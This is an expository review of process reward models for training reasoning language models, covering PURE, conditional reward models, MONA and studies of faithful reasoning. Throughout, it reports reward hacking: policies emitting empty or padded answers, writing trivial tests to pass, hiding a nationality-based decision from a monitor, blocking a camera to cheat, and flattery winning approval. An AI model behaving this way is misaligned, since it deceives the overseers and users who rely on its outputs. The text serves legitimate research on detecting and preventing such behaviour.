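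Suppose the PRM can give negative rewards, and a four-step solution earns 0.8, 0.7, −0.6 and 0.5. Summing the rewards from each step onward gives returns of 1.4, 0.6, −0.1 and 0.5, so training strongly encourages the first step and barely discourages the mistake in the third. Using the minimum instead gives −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and 0. Adding another step with a reward of 0.8 at the start would raise the summed return to 2.2 but leave the minimum at −0.6.

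Taking the minimum penalises the two good steps before the mistake as much as the mistake itself. An outcome reward would also penalise them, so PURE loses part of the precision that step labels are supposed to provide.

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K's human labels, so their results concern learned step scores in general rather than the errors of sampled labels. They trained policies on about 8,000 MATH problems with three kinds of reward: the PRM's scores alone, checked answers alone, and the PRM's scores plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks.

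| Policy | Before training | Checked answers | PRM only | PRM and 10% checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The versions trained with a PRM matched the MATH500 accuracy of the version trained on checked answers alone in about 30% as many training steps. Training collapsed at step 25 with the usual sum of step rewards.

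Nearly all of the 53.3's five-point lead over checked answers comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The combined version solved 33 of them and the checked-answer version solved 24. The two are almost level on the other four benchmarks. The combination's lead with Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing because it appears on four of the five benchmarks. All these figures come from the best checkpoint saved during training, which favours methods that peak and then collapse.

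PURE delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. With PRM scores alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy dropped sharply at training step 270 while its reward kept rising, and every run of this kind collapsed in a similar way. The policy wrote irrelevant pleasantries or nothing. Taking the minimum step score can't discourage this, because a response with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score. Cheng and colleagues point out that a PRM scores each step without seeing what follows, so it can't detect that a harmless opening is the whole answer. Gadetsky and colleagues saw the same empty answers with a PRM trained on human labels.

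Checking the final answers on a tenth of the problems was enough to stop these collapses, because an empty answer is always wrong. But when the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer check didn't catch the repetition, and training collapsed within five updates.

### The conditional reward model under optimisation

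Zhang, Shan and colleagues claim that their conditional reward model resists hacking even without checked answers. Its step reward is the change in $\log S_t$, where $S_t$ is the estimated probability that the solution is still sound and $h_t$ is the risk that step $t$ ruins it:

$$r_t = \log S_t - \log S_{t-1} = \log(1-h_t)$$

The sum of the rewards telescopes to $\log S_T$, the logarithm of the model's final estimate of the probability that the solution is sound. No reward can be above zero, so adding filler steps never raises the sum. A filler step with $h = 0.02$ lowers it by about 0.02, and a hundred of them lower it by about 2.

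The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 57,000 mathematics problems. The conditional model, the ordinary PRM and PQM all learned from Math-Shepherd's sampled labels. The table gives the average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Reward | Without checked answers | With checked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 | not tested |
| PQM | 36.6 | not tested |
| PURE | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| PRIME | not applicable | 44.5 |
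| Conditional reward model | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Checked answers alone | not applicable | 43.7 |

When the ordinary PRM or PQM supplied the rewards, rewards rose quickly, but the policy's solutions became long and repetitive and its accuracy fell. The policy trained with the conditional model avoided this and did better than one trained on checked answers alone. Almost half of that lead comes from AIME 2024, where it solved 13 of 30 problems and the policy trained on checked answers solved nine. With checked answers added to the conditional rewards, the policy solved only ten, so differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

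The guarantee from reward shaping doesn't explain the robustness. It applies when the last reward makes the total depend on the true outcome, but without checked answers the total here is the reward model's final estimate. The sign of the rewards explains the absence of padding, and clipping would have a similar effect. But rewards that are never positive could also favour stopping early, since a single safe sentence receives almost no penalty. The policy did not collapse in this way in the reported runs, and the formula alone doesn't explain why. Testing whether the robustness lasts would require longer training and other policies.

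### DeepSeek's objections and the replies

The best-known case against training with PRMs comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose researchers helped write Math-Shepherd. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct answers and for following a format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored outcomes or steps, because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model would also take a lot of computation and complicate the training process.

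The report lists PRMs among its failed attempts, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, summarises the reasons. Besides the problems of reward hacking and retraining, it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

OmegaPRM and PRIME deal fairly well with the difficulty of defining steps. OmegaPRM works with arbitrary runs of tokens, and PRIME gives every token a reward. Sampling also removes the need to judge steps directly, but only for questions with reference answers. A program can check the policy's answers to those questions too, so a PRM trained on sampled labels is useful only if it adds something to that check, such as faster learning or rewards on questions without reference answers. PURE provides some evidence of both benefits, though with a PRM trained on human labels.

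Most of the evidence on reward hacking supports DeepSeek. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 solutions per step, while PURE's policy, trained on PRM scores alone with the same number of solutions per step, began to fail at step 270. DeepSeek saw the same danger outside mathematics, so it used its learned preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps when it trained R1 on general tasks.

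The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) presents PRIME as a way to reduce cost and reward hacking, but PRIME still relies on checking final answers throughout training, as DeepSeek's method does.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that rewarding every step might have prevented R1 from learning to stop and correct itself. This is a reasonable worry about PURE's minimum, because one bad step determines the return even if the policy corrects it later. Rewarding changes in value avoids this problem. If a mistake lowers the value from 0.6 to 0.2 and a correction raises it to 0.7, the two steps together earn 0.1. In Zhang, Shan and colleagues' experiments, phrases such as "let's check" became more frequent during training with the conditional model, so step rewards don't always suppress self-correction. The phrase counts don't show that the checks were useful, though accuracy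 also rose.

### Use in 2026

Sullivan and Koller wrote in 2026 that few researchers had adopted learned PRMs for reinforcement learning, and attributed this to the cost of human step labels and to reward hacking. Sampled labels avoid most of the labeling cost but do not prevent reward hacking. Sullivan and Koller knew of only four papers that had combined GRPO with step-level rewards, although they argue that GRPO contains such rewards implicitly. The August 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* treats checked answers and program tests as the foundation for training reasoning models, and learned scores as a substitute where no exact check exists. Companies disclose little about how they train their strongest models, so the published papers may not reflect what they do.

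Some researchers estimate step rewards directly from sampled completions and outcome rewards, without a learned reward model. Sullivan and Koller describe these methods and consider them less prone to hacking. The policy has no learned scores to exploit, but it can still benefit from lucky guesses and flawed reasoning that reach the right answer. Sampling has to continue as the policy changes, which adds computation throughout training. These methods also need an answer to check, so they don't help with essays or other open-ended work.

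## Whether labels derived from outcomes still supervise the reasoning

Researchers wanted step labels partly for safety. They expected that a model rewarded for each step would reason in ways people can follow and would gain nothing from influencing how people evaluate it later. Both expectations assume that someone examines the steps. A label generated by sampling completions depends only on their final answers, so the safety case for process supervision may not apply to it.

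### The safety case for judging steps

The research organisation Ought made an early version of this case in its essay *The spectrum* (2022). Ought calls a system process-based if people can understand how it divides up a task and directly supervise its reasoning steps. In an outcome-based system, training optimises all the parts together for the final result. For example, a process-based business adviser learns to recommend decisions that look good to a supervisor in advance, while an outcome-based one learns from later profits.

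Ought expects two benefits from process-based systems. They can work on tasks whose outcomes arrive too late to train on, such as forecasting a vaccine's effects over decades. They also have no outcome measure to game, whereas a capable system trained on outcomes might find it easier to score highly by compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution than by doing its job well.

Alongside their experiments on GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues made a safety argument about feedback on steps. Such feedback requires people to understand the task, which is a real drawback. For example, a program can optimise a computer chip's layout for power and area, but judging each design decision takes detailed expert knowledge. However, feedback on steps also selects for reasoning that people understand, whereas training on outcomes may settle on a strategy that nobody can follow if that is the easiest way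 to get a good result.

Their other argument concerns tampering, in which a system corrupts the process that evaluates it. For example, an assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, so that they report more satisfaction. If people evaluate each action separately, the assistant can still change their preferences, but the change adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it. Training therefore doesn't encourage such actions.

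To supervise the reasoning, a step's label must not depend on what happens later, and the training algorithm must not credit a step with later rewards. When Uesato and colleagues trained a policy with their PRM, they treated each step as a separate episode, sampled 96 candidates for it and kept the highest-scoring one. Algorithms that credit each step with the sum of all later rewards fail the second condition, even if people wrote the labels.

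*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) shows what can happen when earlier steps are trained on later rewards. A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then code to pass them. Another model rated the tests for validity and correctness, and the code was rewarded for the share of tests it passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to write the same trivial test ten times, then a program that did little except pass it. The researchers then kept the same rewards but trained each step only on its own reward. The model earned less reward, but its programs did much better on held-out tests.

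### How a sampled label can approve flattery

Uesato and colleagues remark that a person evaluating a step may judge the step itself or rely on an evaluation of its outcome. In the second case, the feedback is given for each step but is still about outcomes. Sampled labels, such as those of Math-Shepherd, are always feedback of this second kind.

Suppose an assistant's outcome label is 1 if the user approves of its finished answer. A woman who wants to open a café asks the assistant whether to sign a lease, but her financial forecast leaves out the rent. The table shows three possible next steps, with eight completions sampled from each.

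| Next step | A careful reader's verdict | Approved out of 8 | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast leaves out the rent, and with rent the café loses money | correct and useful | 4 | 0.5 |
| Few first-time owners plan as well as you have | unsupported flattery | 7 | 0.875 |
| Let's leave the costs for now and look at the menu | avoids the question | 6 | 0.75 |

All three steps get a hard label of 1, and the honest step gets the lowest soft label. Using more completions or rewarding changes in value wouldn't help, because both would still favour whatever gets approved.

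A judge who compared each step with the forecast would rank the honest step first. But direct judgement protects against flattery only if the judge examines the step's content. If the café owner rates every step herself, she may reward the flattery directly. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent a model from winning approval with a single flattering response.

The step about the menu illustrates the tampering argument better. Completions from it win approval because the bad news never comes up, even though the step itself isn't especially pleasing. Someone who asks only whether the step helps decide about the lease has no reason to approve it.

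Deferring to outcomes also has an advantage, because sampled labels can reward good steps that people don't yet understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players thought it looked like a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging moves in advance would have marked it down, while completions sampled after it would have tended to win. Rewarding such steps is useful if the outcome measure is reliable, but dangerous if it isn't.

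The rules of Go define winning exactly, and mathematics datasets define a correct answer almost as exactly. Nothing a model writes can change the reference answer stored in GSM8K, so the tampering argument barely applies there, but the labels still don't check the reasoning directly. Looser answer checks are easier to exploit. In the retrieval work that counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference text, a step that proposes listing every candidate would get good labels. Sampling can't label the steps of a forecast over decades, because there is no outcome to compare with the completions.

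### A test with a frozen model's completions

Farquhar and colleagues make the same objection to sampled labels. Their method, MONA, trains each step on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be. They argue that approval shouldn't depend on a step's observed consequences, and they cite Math-Shepherd among the methods this rules out.

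The researchers tested this with simulated loan applications. A language model summarised each application, then decided from its own summary whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model could therefore raise its reward by letting nationality influence the decision without mentioning it.

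Ordinary reinforcement learning produced this behaviour, and MONA with approval from a language-model rater prevented it. The researchers then replaced the rater with a frozen model that finished the task from each summary, and used the reward for that model's decision as the approval. This approval is a step label sampled from one completion by a separate model. The unwanted behaviour returned, even though each step was still trained only on its own reward. Changing only the nationality in the applications changed the decisions.

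This is the closest direct test of whether sampled labels keep the safety benefits, but the data was designed to reward the unwanted behaviour, and the task had only two steps. The approval also came from fresh completions, whereas a PRM learns from completions in advance and then only predicts success.

Basing approval on predicted reward doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who relies on a prediction market to decide which steps to approve. Traders who notice a hidden sign of nationality in a summary will correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer will approve the step without knowing why. A PRM that has learned which summaries lead to rewarded decisions could make the same prediction.

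In a small follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested approval from learned models in a grid game where an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases. With ideal approval, it behaved as intended in 99.9%. With the best learned approval, it never cheated but behaved as intended in only 11.9%. Heath attributes this result to too little training, since these agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that rarely finishes the task has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The approval models had also learned from examples of both intended and cheating behaviour, a distinction that outcome labels don't make.

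### The contrary evidence from GSM8K

The best evidence that outcome labels can supervise reasoning comes from Uesato and colleagues, who compared their ORM's predictions with two sets of labels for 913 steps in 162 solutions. The predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels, the kind the ORM was trained on, only 77% of the time.

Part of this gap arises because, in a failed solution, the two labels differ for every step before the first mistake, and an ORM that can't predict the mistake will often match the human label. However, the researchers found the same pattern when they looked only at final steps, where the ORM has the whole solution as input. There the two labels differ only if a solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, so the ORM must have scored some of these solutions as incorrect. The researchers suspect that recognising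 a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally.

The researchers then tested whether an outcome reward model (ORM) improves reasoning when it guides training. They started with a 70-billion-parameter language model prompted with only five worked examples. In each round of training, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on some of them. One version learned from every solution with the right answer. The other learned only from the solution that the ORM scored highest, and the researchers retrained the ORM after each round. At test time, both versions used an ORM to choose among 96 solutions.

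One version selected solutions by final answer and the other by outcome reward model (ORM) score, and neither used human step labels. For each version, two raters looked for reasoning errors in solutions to 200 problems, all of which reached the right answer. They found errors in 12.4% of the solutions from the final-answer version and 5.5% of those from the ORM version.

The raters disagreed a lot, which these averages don't show. The table gives the range for these two versions and for a model fine-tuned on GSM8K's worked solutions. The researchers chose that model's answers by majority vote or with an ORM.

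| Training and selection | Average error | Both raters found an error | At least one found an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on right answers, ORM selection | 12.4 | 2.1 | 22.8 |
| Trained on ORM choices, ORM selection | 5.5 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Trained on worked solutions, majority vote | 11.4 | 4.8 | 18.0 |
| Trained on worked solutions, ORM selection | 4.4 | 0.6 | 8.3 |

If an error counts only when both raters found it, the improvement from 12.4% to 5.5% disappears, because the whole gap comes from solutions that only one rater rejected. The raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but most solutions were sound, so the raters would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. The paper prints five solutions that reached the right answer but were flagged for errors. One of them had been rejected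 because of a blank line, and the researchers thought it was sound.

The result for choosing answers is more convincing, because selecting with the ORM reduced reasoning errors under both ways of counting them. A PRM trained on human labels averaged 3.5% error, only slightly better than the ORM. However, the model that wrote the solutions had learned from human reasoning, and so had the ORM, because it started as a copy of that model.

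These findings indirectly support sampled labels, because an ORM's score on a partial solution estimates the same quantity as a soft label. But training used only the ORM's scores for finished solutions, so the experiment didn't test rewards for individual steps.

Uesato and colleagues warn against extending the result beyond mathematics. A wrong step in a mathematics problem usually makes the right answer less likely, so optimising for correct answers also favours correct steps. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the outcome. For example, manipulating people can raise the satisfaction they report. Even in mathematics, the ProcessBench data showed that the link between correct steps and correct answers is weaker on harder problems.

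### Results beyond grade-school mathematics

Little work has measured how a model reasons after training on outcome-derived step rewards, especially outside mathematics. Several papers from 2026 test parts of the question.

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge solutions. The judge writes an analysis, marks each step and predicts whether the final result is correct, but it is rewarded only for that last prediction. Training on 3,200 solutions labelled only by outcome raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. On tasks for tool-using agents, the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

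Fan and colleagues explain the difference with an inequality. Let $Z$ be the written analysis, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome and $R$ what the model represents internally before it writes. If the model's verdict on the outcome is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the analysis adds about the steps. The terms on the right are the initial uncertainty about the outcome, the entropy of a verdict with that error rate, and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the model knew every step label.

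Suppose success and failure are equally likely, so the outcome carries one bit of information, and the model's verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, leaving at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If the step labels determine the outcome, as they nearly do in mathematics, the analysis must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If knowing all the step labels would still leave 0.6 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. Step labels can leave the outcome uncertain for agents, which often fail because they omitted an action or gathered too little evidence, with no single step clearly wrong.

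Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to predict outcomes without judging steps well. During training, its outcome predictions improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell, a decline that did not show in the outcome rewards.

Other experiments test the policy's own reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 reasoning tasks. They cut the model's reasoning short at successive points and checked whether its answer changed. By this measure, the reasoning came to affect the answer less in 19 tasks, and in 18 it ended up with almost no effect. In 17 tasks, it became harder for another model to recover the answer from the reasoning alone. Both measures rose reliably only where training had improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

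Yu and colleagues' result suggests a problem for sampled labels, although they didn't use step rewards. If a model's answer is fixed before it starts to reason, completions from every prefix will probably end in that answer, so every step will get nearly the same label, whatever it contains. Adding rewards for the two properties they had measured improved both without reducing accuracy.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls reasoning faithful if it corresponds to the computation that produced the answer. Correct steps can still be unfaithful, so even a perfect judge of step correctness wouldn't guarantee faithfulness. The survey reports that faithfulness rises at first under outcome-based training and then levels off. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) finds that standard reinforcement learning can raise the reward while the written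 reasoning omits the shortcuts the model uses.

*GRACE* (2026) tests step rewards outside mathematics, on questions that a model answers from supplied text. It uses "faithfulness" differently, to mean whether each step agrees with that text. Rewarding a 1.7-billion-parameter model only for answer quality improved its answers but lowered the faithfulness of its steps from 67.7 to 63.6, as judged by a larger model. Adding a PRM's scores to the reward improved both. That PRM was trained on faithfulness labels for each step, so the result supports judging steps directly but doesn't show how well outcome-derived labels would have worked.

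In mathematics, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares small models trained with different mixtures of step and outcome rewards. The mixture with 90% of the weight on step rewards produced the highest share of logically valid solutions, 60%. The step rewards depend on agreement with known intermediate steps, so they too supervise the reasoning more directly than sampled labels do.
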